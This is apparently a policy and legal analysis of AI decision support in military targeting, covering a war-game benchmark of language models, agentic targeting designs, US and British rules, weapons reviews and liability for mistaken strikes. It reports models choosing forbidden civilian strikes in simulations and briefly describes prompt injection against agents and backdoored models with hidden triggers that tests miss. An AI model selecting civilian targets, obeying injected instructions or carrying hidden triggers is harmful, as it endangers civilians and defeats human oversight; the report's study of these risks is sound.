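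Each model played 30 simulations, ten each set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East, for a total of 90. Drinkall gave every civilian and dual-use strike a fixed death toll, averaged from three historical attacks. The tolls ranged from five for a bridge to 221 for a residential city.

| | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with at least one civilian strike | About two-thirds | About one-third | About one-sixth |
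| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

The average death toll assigned to civilian and dual-use strikes rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Civilian strikes varied little by region. The only statistically reliable difference between models in the number of civilian strikes was between Llama and Gemini.

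The first row looks alarming partly because each simulation contains 252 choices, with six countries making three choices in each of 14 turns. Even Llama's 3.47 civilian strikes are about 1.4% of its actions. A longer simulation would probably have produced more breaches from the same model. However, the list named the targets plainly, so selecting "refugee camp" was not a misidentification. The benchmark measures how often models select forbidden options, whereas the Minab staff had a file that listed a school as military.

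Drinkall acknowledges that offering the models so many strikes may have encouraged aggression, and that the invented death tolls allow only comparisons between models. He tested three public models, all now old, rather than versions adapted for military use, and had no human players to compare them with. In a real headquarters, a lawyer would very likely stop a proposal to bomb a refugee camp. The dual-use strikes may be more relevant to decision support, because a reviewer could easily approve a well-written case for hitting a power station without examining the effect on a nearby hospital.

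### Agents and the judgement before approval

An AI agent connects a language model to tools, such as database searches or the controls of a camera, and to a memory of earlier steps. It plans a step, carries it out, reads the result and plans the next one. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, considers agents that combine reports from many sensors into one picture. In one of her examples, radar measures a vehicle at 45 miles per hour and a camera tracker measures 38. The agent could conclude that both have found the same vehicle. The operator would then see one vehicle, and if the agent was wrong, nothing on the screen would show that there were two.

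Davidovic notes that there is no public evidence that language-model agents are at the core of Lattice, Anduril's battle-management software. But the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for agents in everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and she expects armed forces to use them for this work.

She starts from the wide agreement among governments that human judgement must have some place in decisions to use force. She reasons that this requirement means something only if a person's judgement is part of the explanation of why the military struck one target and not another. Much of that explanation lies in how the intelligence was gathered and interpreted. An AI agent that does this work chooses which sensor to consult, which of two conflicting reports to rely on and when to involve a person. It also breaks the commander's goal into smaller ones, and its memory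 of earlier events can change how it interprets new ones. The agent has therefore made the most important choices before an officer approves the target.

Davidovic anticipates the objection that a human still makes the final decision. She compares the officer to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because the police left out his alibi. The prosecutor signed the papers, but the omission explains the mistake. She also doubts that people could supervise such an agent as it works, because they would need another AI system to keep up with it. She concludes that armed forces cannot justifiably use these agents to combine data or manage battles in lethal operations, now or in the foreseeable future.

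The comparison is a good one, but the police officer who hid the alibi is human. Commanders have always relied on analysts who choose what to show them, and few people would conclude that those commanders exercise no judgement. So the objection to agents can't rest on selection alone. It also depends on the claim that nobody can question an agent's selections as they could question an analyst's. Davidovic offers reasons for this, including the randomness of language models and the large number of choices an agent makes, but how far they hold depends on what the system records and where it has to stop.

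Braga, Barbieri and colleagues (2026), in *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making*, describe a planned system for Brazil's armed forces that is designed to preserve human judgement. A central agent divides a request among specialised agents, each with access to only some of the data and tools. Every recommendation comes with a justification that users can trace to the sources consulted. The agents may suggest an attack but never carry one out, and nothing that would affect a weapon can proceed without human approval. The system logs who gave each instruction.

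Nobody has tested this design, and Braga and colleagues acknowledge serious weaknesses in agents generally. Agents fail more often on long tasks because errors accumulate. If each of ten independent steps were right 98% of the time, all ten would be right only 82% of the time. An enemy can also hide instructions in a document the agent will read, an attack known as prompt injection. In systems without adequate safeguards, some attacks on groups of cooperating agents have succeeded every time.

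Traceable sources would answer part of Davidovic's objection. If an agent read the alibi and left it out, a log of everything it consulted would expose the omission. If it never searched the system that held the alibi, even a complete log would not reveal the gap, as might have happened with the analyst's unlinked note at Minab. To catch that, somebody would have to see a list of the systems the agent did not search.

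An approval gate at the end also comes too late to catch some errors. Suppose an agent studying the invented block discards a drone report that found nothing suspicious, because a newer report mentions couriers. The officer at the final gate sees only the newer report, whereas an officer asked to approve the discard would have seen both. But if the agent makes 50 such choices per file and a reviewer spends ten seconds on each, the review takes more than eight minutes, and only six are available. The staff would have to reserve the early gates for choices that could change the legal assessment, such as dropping contrary evidence or deciding that two people are the same man.

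Davidovic thinks a ban is unrealistic. She proposes limiting how far removed human judgement may be from the outcome, and having some of the control software work without a language model interpreting it. A gate that the agent cannot reinterpret or skip would fit the second proposal. She would still object that the officers at these gates mostly check whether the agent is working properly, which requires different training from judging whether a building is a lawful target.

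## Rules and reviews before a system is used

Engineers have to build an approval gate into an AI agent before a headquarters receives it, and they are more likely to do so if a rule or contract requires one. The best-known US rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The department's AI strategy of January 2026 covers far more software but is mostly about adopting it quickly. Britain has Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, a Ministry of Defence policy from November 2024 on making military AI dependable. More than 50 states have endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the US government launched in 2023. The oldest of these rules is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which requires states to review new weapons.

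| Rule | What it covers | Binding force | Who checks | What staff must document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems | Binding inside the Pentagon | Pentagon testers and lawyers; for some autonomous weapons, also senior officials | Tests, legal review, operator training, and why a system needs no senior review |
| US AI strategy, 2026 | AI throughout the Pentagon | The defence secretary's instructions to the department | Pentagon leaders | Mainly progress on its chosen projects |
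| JSP 936 | AI throughout the Ministry of Defence | Binding inside the ministry, but not a statute | Senior officers responsible for AI within the ministry | Ethical risks, and evidence that the system is safe and reliable |
| Political Declaration | All military AI | A political promise, not a treaty | Each state, for itself | Methods, data sources and design, so that defence staff can audit them |
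| Article 36 | New weapons, means and methods of warfare | Treaty law for states party to the Protocol | Each state, for itself | Nothing specified |

None of the five gives an outside body the power to check a system before a force uses it.

### The US directive on autonomy in weapons

Under the directive, the Pentagon must design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require a person to approve each attack. The think tank CNAS (2023) notes that the wording has not changed since the first version in 2012, and that the US government has made it central to its position in UN talks on autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association points out that the 2023 version still does not explain what "appropriate levels" means.

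A single fixed level of human judgement would not suit every case, because a gun that shoots down incoming missiles leaves seconds for judgement, while a planned air strike may leave days. But without a definition, the reviewing officials decide what meets the standard, and the directive does not require them to publish their reasons.

Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. The definition includes weapons whose software identifies potential targets, draws the operator's attention to them or ranks the selected ones, all typical jobs of decision-support software. However, the directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". It may therefore cover a function in a combat vehicle but not the same function on an intelligence analyst's computer.

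Rosen and Anderson-Samways conclude that the directive does not cover decision-support systems. The text supports this conclusion for stand-alone software, but software connected to a weapon is a harder case. The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system to include the related equipment that a weapon needs to function. An operator of the Maven Smart System can select a target and order the attack from one screen. A Pentagon lawyer could argue that the screen is part of the weapon system, or that it only passes orders to the weapons. The second reading is easier to defend because aircraft and missiles can attack without Maven.

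Even if the directive covered Maven as part of a semi-autonomous weapon, its strictest procedure would not apply. That procedure requires three senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, unless the deputy secretary waives this for urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from it but still need realistic testing, a legal review, data sources that the relevant staff can audit, and displays that trained operators readily understand. The armed services must also certify that they have trained the operators.

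The directive's safeguards are meant to prevent an "unintended engagement", the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The term also covers civilian harm beyond what the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. According to published accounts of Minab, planners selected the building the missiles hit but were wrong about what it was. Whether the attack was "unintended" depends on whether commanders intended to strike that building or an IRGC facility. Testing whether a weapon hits the selected target cannot reveal this kind of mistake.

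This directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. The deadline fell on 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version since, though it may have issued one without publicity.

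The memorandum gives little indication of whether the update will address decision support. It tells the Pentagon to adopt AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A tool could meet that condition by sending its target list to the correct officer, even if the list was badly flawed. The memorandum's section on accountability concerns censorship, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy, according to the summary in Edwards's *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (2026). NSPM-11 also replaced a Biden-era memorandum on AI in national security and the guidance issued under it.

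The Pentagon has also revised its targeting doctrine, which guides how staff run the targeting cycle. The revision, approved in April 2026, has not been released, but NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries a Bloomberg report on it. A new chapter describes an expected move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also calls for clear ethical guidelines on AI-enhanced decisions but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select targets autonomously. This is compatible with the new chapter, because the official was describing present practice and the chapter concerns the future.

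### Policies that reach decision support directly

The 2026 strategy is not limited to weapon systems. It promotes AI agents and sets a goal of deploying new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. Its premise is that moving too slowly is riskier than using imperfectly aligned AI, meaning AI that does not fully follow its users' intentions. A team can rerun stored test files within 30 days, but it cannot find out how a model performs as the seasons change, and Maven reportedly did badly in snow, among other conditions.

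NSPM-11 adds some requirements that favour caution. AI for national security must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and agencies must test it for security and reliability. Mondaq expects officials to turn these principles into contract terms. Until they do, a supplier has no numerical standard to meet, such as a maximum false-alarm rate for a tool that flags buildings.

JSP 936 applies to AI across British defence, so a project team can't avoid it by arguing that a target-ranking tool is not a weapon. The team has to assess the ethical risks and refer the most serious cases to more senior decision-makers. The policy's weakness is that the Ministry of Defence sets the rules, applies them and judges whether it has complied. It can also amend them without a vote in Parliament.

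The Political Declaration has a similarly wide scope. Its final text, from November 2023, commits states to ensure that senior officials oversee high-consequence uses of AI, including uses other than weapons. States also agree to test systems throughout their lives and to train the people who use them or approve their use. The training must cover the systems' limits and the risk of automation bias. Staff must also use "appropriate care", a phrase whose legal meaning the next section examines. These commitments suit decision support better than much of Directive 3000.09 does, but a state that ignores them breaks no treaty and does not have to report its compliance.

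The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239 on military AI in December 2024. The resolution covers more than weapons and affirms that international law applies at every stage of an AI system's life, including design and testing. It asked states for their views but created no inspection or reporting system. A further resolution in 2025 provided for informal talks in Geneva in 2026. A separate group of government experts, working under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, has a mandate to develop possible rules on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026. Even if the group agrees on rules, they could leave out software that recommends a target to a person.

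### Whether Article 36 covers software that advises

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Government lawyers and technical experts ask whether a treaty bans the item, and whether armed forces can direct it at a military target and limit its effects. They also consider how the armed forces expect to use it. The Protocol lets each state choose its own review procedure and does not require it to publish the review.

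Article 36 of Additional Protocol I binds Britain. The United States is not a party to the Protocol, but its own policy requires legal reviews of weapons. Directive 3000.09 requires these reviews to address all applicable domestic and international law whenever the Pentagon buys or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

The Protocol does not define "means" or "method" of warfare. Lawyers usually take "means" to include weapons and equipment used in fighting, and "methods" to include the ways forces use them. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want mandatory reviews of decision-support systems as means or methods of warfare. Klaudia Klonowska, the legal researcher from the panel in The Hague, also argues in academic work that Article 36 reviews should cover these systems.

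The argument for including decision support tools in weapons reviews is that they influence who is attacked. A legal adviser with six minutes per file can't discover that developers trained a tool on the wrong category of people, but a review before purchase can examine the training data before any strike relies on it. The word "method" in Article 36 of Additional Protocol I also suggests that the drafters had more than physical weapons in mind. If an army organises its attacks around a machine-generated list, the list is arguably part of how it fights.

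Opponents can reply that software which only informs a person injures nobody, and that the law already governs the attack itself. If influencing an attack were enough to require a weapons review, radios, weather forecasts and spreadsheets would need one too. An Article 36 review may also be poorly suited to decision aids. Very few are unlawful in every use, so a lawyer could approve one on the condition that commanders use it lawfully, without resolving the difficult questions.

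The objection about radios and spreadsheets is sound against a rule that covers everything a headquarters uses, but a state can decide what to review based on what the output contributes to an attack. A map display that shows roads and the positions of friendly troops would then need ordinary testing but no weapons review. The Maven Smart System also looks like a map, but it labels objects as hostile and proposes weapons to use against them, so those functions should have a weapons review.

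The case for a review before use is strongest for the target-ranking tool, because its developers choose what puts a person near the top. According to +972 Magazine's source, the team that trained Lavender counted some civil defence workers as Hamas operatives. Reviewers who examined the training labels could have asked why people with no part in the fighting were included, and refused approval until the developers removed them. The lawyers who later saw only a name and a score could not have checked the labels.

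Forces often use harm estimators to spare civilians, and the estimators do not choose targets. Requiring a weapons review could delay a tool that is better than guesswork. But if an estimator consistently predicts three deaths where ten occur, commanders will approve attacks they should have rejected or redesigned. A proportionate review would focus on what the estimate leaves out and whether the display shows the worst outcome as well as the average. Britain could require such a review through JSP 936 even if its lawyers decided that an estimator is not a means of warfare.

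### A hypothetical targeting system in the US buying process

The Pentagon buys most of its custom software through the Software Acquisition Pathway, a set of procedures for planning a program and then releasing software in short cycles. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined whether these procedures and related guidance give a program office enough direction to buy targeting AI.

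One study assessed guidance on five concerns in the planning phase of two hypothetical systems. The first combines optical images, radar and signals intelligence to recommend targets to a human operator. The second, included for comparison, is a conventional flight planner that calculates fuel-efficient routes. The study rated guidance "explicit" if it specified a requirement, a responsible role, a decision trigger or the content of a document, "partial" if it was relevant but too general to apply consistently, and "absent" if there was nothing useful.

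| Concern | Rating for targeting AI | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Partial | No minimum standards for provenance, labelling quality or versions |
| Testing | Explicit | The AI-specific advice is in supplementary guidance that an office may overlook |
| Security and traceability | Partial | No required record linking each release to its data, model and settings |
| Management after fielding | Partial | No clear triggers for retraining or renewed approval |
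| Human oversight | Partial | No required document or review point |

Existing procedures were generally sufficient for the flight planner. A mission planner can check a route against known fuel, weight and weather figures, whereas the targeting operator has to recognise when a probabilistic recommendation is unreliable. Under Pentagon policy, the manager of the targeting program must provide for human control. But Lugo and Davis found no fixed point in the pathway at which someone must verify, before the program moves from planning to development, that the operator can override or disengage the system.

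The "partial" rating describes the written guidance and does not measure how often oversight fails. Oversight could still work if a capable program office added everything the guidance lacks, and it could fail under perfect documents if a careless office accepted an unusable override button. Only one of the two researchers, the one with defence-acquisition experience, assigned the ratings, so another expert might rate some concerns differently. The study did not follow a real program or examine the phase when developers build and release software.

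Its main list of governing documents dates from November 2025, before the new AI strategy and NSPM-11, and does not include Directive 3000.09. If lawyers treated the hypothetical system as part of a semi-autonomous weapon, the directive's rules on training and displays would fill some of the oversight gap. They would not do so for a stand-alone tool, so the finding still applies to most decision support.

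Lugo and Davis propose an AI branch of the pathway that would require content on training data, retraining and human oversight. The traceability requirement would be especially useful after a strike. The decision record in the invented headquarters lists "software version 3.2", but that entry helps an investigator only if somebody has preserved the model, data and settings that made up that version.

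Since 8 September 2026, the Pentagon has required teams that use AI in software development to record the models, versions and significant datasets used to generate or test the software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. These records could show which model wrote part of a targeting program, but not which model recommended a building as a target, because the rule applies to software development.

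### When an update needs a new review

Maven's developers revised the software every 90 days during the Scarlet Dragon exercises. A full legal review of every correction would include changes as minor as spelling, but a single review at purchase would soon be out of date. Lugo and Davis warn that program teams may treat a major change to a model as an ordinary software update and skip the checks it needs.

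Directive 3000.09 requires changes made after initial operational testing to be tested again to ensure that they have not weakened critical safety features. An approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environments or targets, or the expected enemy countermeasures, change enough to fall outside the earlier approval. This list is a good starting point for decision support, because everything on it except the algorithms can change while the code stays the same. A building detector may need more testing when it is moved from a desert to a flooded city than when it is updated for use in the same desert.

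An update that improves a system's test score can still need a review. Suppose an update to the software in the invented town raises its detection rate from 90% to 97% and its false-alarm rate from 5% to 8%. On the supplier's test set, half of which shows military buildings, overall accuracy rises from 92.5% to 94.5%. In the town, where 1% of buildings are in military use, the new version correctly flags 97 buildings and wrongly flags 792, which gives the legal adviser 297 more mistaken flags to deal with than before. The share of flags that are right falls from 15.4% to 10.9%, even though the supplier can call the new version more accurate.

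A workable rule would separate technical retesting from legal review. Every update would be tested on the same stored files, including cases that earlier versions got wrong. Legal advisers would review an update if it changed what a label means, who can appear on a list, which sources the software searches or what the display leaves out. Changing "vehicle" to "hostile vehicle" is a one-word change, but it adds a judgement about allegiance. Replacing one language model with another, as the Pentagon reportedly did with Claude in Maven, should also trigger legal review unless tests show that the summaries still include the facts that the legal advice depends on.

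The force also has to know that an update has happened. NSPM-11 requires agencies to use contract clauses to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system the agencies rely on. The clauses are meant to keep suppliers from interfering with military operations. If agencies enforce them, they would also prevent a supplier from changing a model without the agency's agreement.

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth signed Pentagon guidance on 28 September 2026 that aims to avoid repeated checks of counter-drone equipment. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that the armed services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Lawyers should review counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information, while systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, will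 not face extensive review. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon issued the corrected version in November.

The guidance covers only counter-drone systems, where delay can leave troops exposed to attack. If the same approach were applied to targeting software, a sensor program that labels people as threats could escape scrutiny because it is not a weapon, and staff might not recognise a change as material until they had tested it. The guidance also requires a signed explanation when officials reject a request. A similar rule for decision support should require signed reasons for approvals as well, since an investigator will usually examine a system that somebody approved.

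### Proposals on scope, reliability, training and monitoring

*AI for Military Decision-Making*, a 2025 report by Emelia Probasco and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls for clear limits on what each system is for, thorough training and continuing attention to risk. Limiting the scope of use may be easiest. An approval could allow a tool to find armoured vehicles in daylight drone video from a named region, but not to rank people. A legal adviser could check that sentence in seconds. But a written limit works only if staff see it, so the software should display a warning whenever someone uses it outside the approved place or task.

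Rosen and Anderson-Samways, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, want the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to decision support. They propose making one named person in the chain of command accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. This would make it harder for everyone involved to deny responsibility for a mistake. It could also put all the blame on the last user, as Holland Michel feared, so the record should also name the people who approved the software.

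They also want operators to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage of the targeting cycle. The invented headquarters has six minutes for each of its 600 files, so dividing that time among four stages would leave 90 seconds per review. The requirement would improve decisions only if the commander accepted fewer recommendations or assigned more staff. Otherwise, four people might sign off on a target without any of them having time to open the source.

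On reliability, the IAPS memo calls for acquisition standards and for more testing before a Pentagon team set up under the 2026 defence authorisation act completes its framework for assessing AI models. The memo also makes proposals on deliberate tampering, which accuracy tests can miss. Researchers have trained models that behave normally until a specific trigger appears, and ordinary test files may never contain that trigger. Simulated operations with an active adversary would be a better test, though even they can't prove that no hidden trigger exists.

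Both proposals include training, and IAPS extends it to commanders and technical staff. Instructors could also test a headquarters on practice files with planted errors, such as a missing contrary report, and the headquarters would have to pass before it started using a tool.

After a system enters service, the force could monitor it by repeating the random check of 50 flagged buildings each month. In a sample this small, a fall from eight correct flags to six could easily be chance, but a fall to one would justify suspending the system while engineers look for the cause. Someone must have the authority to suspend it, and the approval should name that person before the first list arrives.

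## Who is legally answerable when a recommendation is wrong

Suppose the commander in the invented town approves the attack on the three-storey block instead of sending the file back. The block contains only flats. The bomb hits at night and kills nine civilians, eight asleep in the block and the watchman next door.

Who is legally responsible for deaths that result from a wrong recommendation depends on why it was wrong and what each person knew. A claim against the state requires different proof from a prosecution of the commander, so one can succeed even if the other fails.

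### What each form of responsibility requires

A state is responsible for an act that is attributable to it and breaches its international obligations. *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* (West, 2024) explains that armed forces are organs of the state, so their conduct in war counts as the state's own even when they exceed their orders. A responsible state must stop the wrongful conduct and make reparation, for example by paying compensation.

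Individual criminal liability is harder to establish, because a violation of the law of armed conflict is not automatically a war crime. *The Iranian School Strike* (Rona, 2026) gives the example of prisoners of war, who have a treaty right to musical instruments. A camp commander who refuses them breaks the law but apparently commits no crime. To convict someone of a war crime, a prosecutor must prove both a serious violation and a guilty state of mind.

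Criminal lawyers distinguish several mental states. People act with purpose when they want a result, and with knowledge when they are practically certain it will happen. A reckless person recognises a serious risk and takes it anyway. A negligent person misses a risk that a careful person would have noticed.

| Form of responsibility | Who bears it | State of mind the accuser must prove |
|---|---|---|
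| State responsibility | The attacking state | None, unless the rule it broke contains one |
| War crime | The individual | Intent and knowledge; on a disputed wider view, recklessness |
| Command responsibility | A superior whose subordinates committed a crime | The superior knew, or had reason to know, and failed to prevent or punish it |
| Military discipline, US example | A serving member of the armed forces | Wilful or negligent failure to perform a duty |

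The dispute over recklessness matters most for mistaken strikes. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), generally requires intent and knowledge. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took a wider view in 2003, when it tried the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić for attacks on civilians in Sarajevo. It held that "wilfully" attacking civilians includes attacking them recklessly, but not merely negligently. *"Mistakes" in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) finds significant support for that view in the case law and in the commentaries of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), but acknowledges that the courts have been inconsistent.

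Cox (2021), in *Recklessness Intent and War Crimes*, criticises the wider view for relying mainly on international tribunals even though states have the primary responsibility for trying these offences. Part of the disagreement is about language. Lawyers from some civil-law countries take "intentionally" to include recklessness, while common-law lawyers usually limit it to purpose or knowledge (Opinio Juris, *Was the Kunduz Hospital Attack a War Crime?*, 2016). The US military generally takes "willfully" to mean "deliberately" (Kumar, *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, 2026).

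An honest mistake can therefore be careless without being a war crime. A commander who sincerely believes that the block is a command post does not intend to attack civilians, even if the grounds for that belief are poor. The state cannot use the commander's belief as a defence if the rule it broke does not require intent.

### Five versions of the strike

If the enemy faked radio traffic and couriers so well that every independent source pointed to a command post, nobody could have found the error. The commander, the legal adviser and the developer have then committed no crime and neglected no duty. Command responsibility does not arise either, because it requires a crime by a subordinate.

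Legal opinion is divided on whether the state is responsible. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026) treats distinction as an objective obligation, so an attack on a civilian building breaches it whatever the attacker believed. But it notes that the United States considers a reasonable, good-faith belief enough to comply. Rona also doubts that a good-faith mistake breaches distinction. If the obligation is objective, the state owes reparation for the nine deaths, but if a reasonable, good-faith belief is enough, it broke no rule and any payment to the families is voluntary.

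West thinks states that use autonomous weapons accept responsibility for the weapons' unpredictable errors, because some risk of error is inherent in the technology. Her reasoning would also apply to a force that adopts decision support knowing that some mistakes will pass every check.

**Someone skipped a feasible check.** Suppose the previous day's drone footage shows children at the door, but the analyst did not open it and the commander assumed somebody had. The state has breached its duty to take precautions, even if the mistake about the building was sincere. The commander was negligent, but negligence is not enough for a war crime. Rona, who helped draft the ICC's detailed definitions of crimes, says the drafters deliberately left out failures of precaution because they considered the standards too vague for criminal punishment.

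Military discipline can cover this case. Article 92 of the US Uniform Code of Military Justice punishes dereliction of duty, including negligent dereliction by someone who should have known of the duty. It could apply to the analyst, the commander, and a legal adviser whose job included asking for the date of the image. Their general is not liable under command responsibility, because the analyst's omission was not a war crime, but the general may have been derelict in failing to organise the checks.

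A commander might approve an attack even after a legal adviser warns that the database entry is 14 months old and that people may now live in the block. If recklessness is enough for liability, a prosecutor could argue that the commander accepted the possibility of killing civilians. Under the Rome Statute's stricter test, a warning that people *may* live there would rarely prove intent to attack civilians. The wording of the warning matters, because "this entry is old" gives the commander much less information than "two families moved in last month".

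An adviser who records a warning in the file has done the job, and the decision belongs to the commander. An adviser who removed the warning to ease approval could be guilty of dereliction. A superior who learns of the warning after the strike must have the strike investigated and, if there was a crime, see that those responsible face punishment. Failing to do so can make the superior criminally liable.

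**The commander knew the error rate.** The engineer has explained that about 38 of every 100 buildings with a file like this one are not in military use. Approving one attack on that basis may be reckless, but the commander does not know that this building is civilian. If the commander approves ten such attacks and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one hits a non-military building is 99%. A prosecutor could argue that the commander therefore knew a non-military building would be hit. The defence would reply that the court must judge each attack separately, and that the commander never knew which file was wrong. The Galić case did not involve statistical knowledge of this kind.

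A general who knows the error rate and keeps demanding approvals may also face charges. In the case of the Bosnian Croat commander Tihomir Blaškić, the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeals judges accepted that a person giving an order has a sufficient state of mind if they are aware of a substantial likelihood that a crime will follow. But somebody must still have committed the crime, so the dispute over recklessness affects the general as well as the commander giving the approvals.

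Suppose a developer knew that its software treated old database entries as new ones and concealed this by leaving it out of the test report. The commander and the legal adviser had no indication of the defect and reasonably relied on the report. The state may still be responsible because its own forces carried out the attack, and its claim to have taken precautions fails if ordinary acceptance tests would have exposed the defect.

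The developer could face a fraud prosecution or a contract claim. A war-crimes charge would be much harder to prove, because the Rome Statute requires someone who assists a crime to act "for the purpose of facilitating" it, and the developer's purpose was to sell software. West says the law has ways to hold manufacturers and programmers accountable, but victims may be unable to use them. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), relatives of people killed when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner sued the US government and companies involved in making the ship's air-defence system. A federal appeals court rejected both sets of claims.

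### The reasonable commander

A commander applies targeting law before an attack, with incomplete information, while a court applies it afterwards, knowing who died. Nasu (2025) calls these the operational and adjudicative applications of the law and argues that they follow different logics. The reasonable commander standard limits the effect of hindsight by comparing the commander's decision with the one a competent commander would have made in the same position, with reasonable use of the information available at the time.

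An early example is the trial of the German general Lothar Rendulic, who ordered the devastation of the Norwegian region of Finnmark in 1944 because he expected Soviet troops to pursue him. They did not pursue him as he had feared. An American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge in 1948 because it judged his decision by the situation as it had appeared to him.

"Available" information can mean what the commander knew, what the commander could have learned by asking, or what someone elsewhere in the armed forces knew but the commander had no practical way to obtain. A charge of intent or recklessness depends on what the commander knew. Negligence also covers what the commander should have asked. The case against the state can extend to information held elsewhere in the armed forces, because the state is responsible for how its agencies share information. Kumar cites commentators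 who argue that the duty to gather information before an attack can extend up the chain of command, since senior officers can order measures that junior ones cannot.

The standard should include knowledge of how the software fails, at least where that knowledge could change the decision. A commander who has heard that only 15% of flags in this town are right would not make reasonable use of that information by treating a flag as proof. If the standard ignored error rates, a commander who refused the engineer's briefing would be in a better legal position than one who listened.

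A commander can know that a radar confuses birds with drones without understanding its circuits. The best objection to requiring commanders to understand AI models is that they already rely on others to certify radars and missiles, and that a duty to understand every model would be impossible to meet. But they can know a decision-support system's local error rate, the age of its data and the conditions in which it tends to fail. If the force never measured these, the failure lies first with those who fielded the system. The commander still has to ask whether anyone tested it for this use.

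Oona Hathaway proposes similar reasoning for harm estimates, telling a panel reported by The Daily Pennsylvanian (2024) that forces should assess proportionality in light of their past performance. If ten strikes were expected to kill 30 civilians in total but killed 90, a commander whose next file estimates three deaths has reason to expect closer to nine. Hathaway is proposing a reform, but the existing standard already supports the same conclusion if the commander has seen the earlier results.

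### West's reading of "appropriate care"

West points out that the Political Declaration's phrase "appropriate care" is not an established standard in the law of armed conflict or international criminal law. She reads it as requiring commanders and operators to make conscious decisions for the particular context, informed by what the system does, their training on it, the target and its surroundings, and the law.

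In her view, before relying on AI for targeting, a commander needs to know how many people or objects in the area have a doubtful status and how well the system tells them apart. The commander also needs to know how often the data are updated and how the system weighs new information against old. Finally, the commander needs to know whether the system leans towards sparing ambiguous targets and whether staff can program it to respect limits beyond those in the law, such as a rule against attacking schools.

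She also proposes comparing the system with the available staff. If the system is worse at distinguishing targets or estimating harm, the commander may not rely on it, and breaks the law by doing so even if no civilian dies. The principle is sensible but hard to apply when two methods make different mistakes. In the invented town, the software misses fewer military buildings than the analysts, but a smaller share of the buildings it flags are military. The analysts' list is safer for deciding what to bomb, though the software may be more useful for deciding where to send a drone. "Appropriate care" therefore depends on what the commander uses the output for.

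### The responsibility-gap argument

West calls the fear of an accountability gap overblown. The fear comes largely from two philosophers. Andreas Matthias, in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), wrote about learning machines in general, and Robert Sparrow, in *Killer Robots* (2007), applied a related argument to autonomous weapons. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they could foresee and control its behaviour sufficiently.
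2. A learning machine acts on what it has learned from data, so its makers cannot fully foresee or control what it will do.
3. Its users cannot do so either.
4. The machine itself cannot bear responsibility, because nobody can meaningfully punish it.
5. For some of the harm it causes, therefore, nobody is responsible.
6. Fighting a war justly requires that someone can justly bear responsibility for the deaths, so armed forces should not use such machines.

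The last premise is Sparrow's. The third premise is weaker for decision support, because a commander can refuse a recommendation. But that power is of little use to a commander who can't find out that the recommendation is wrong, so the remaining gap concerns knowledge more than control.

The first premise is also open to challenge. Someone who drives a car with failing brakes cannot foresee which pedestrian it will hit, but is still responsible for driving it. Likewise, a commander can be responsible for using an unpredictable system where its mistakes kill people. This argument works only if the commander knew or should have known that the system was unpredictable, so it does not cover an error that nobody could have found. West accepts that such cases will occasionally leave no individual criminally liable, but replies that this also happens with deaths caused by conventional weapons,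 and that the state can still be responsible.

Another reply is to assign responsibility before anything goes wrong. In *Military AI Challenges Human Accountability*, Khachatryan proposes a "responsibility matrix" built into a system's logs that would link each stage, from data collection to use in the field, to named people or teams with the power to act. Several people can also be responsible for the same deaths. If a developer hid a defect and an analyst skipped a check, a court can judge each on their own conduct without dividing a fixed amount of blame between them.

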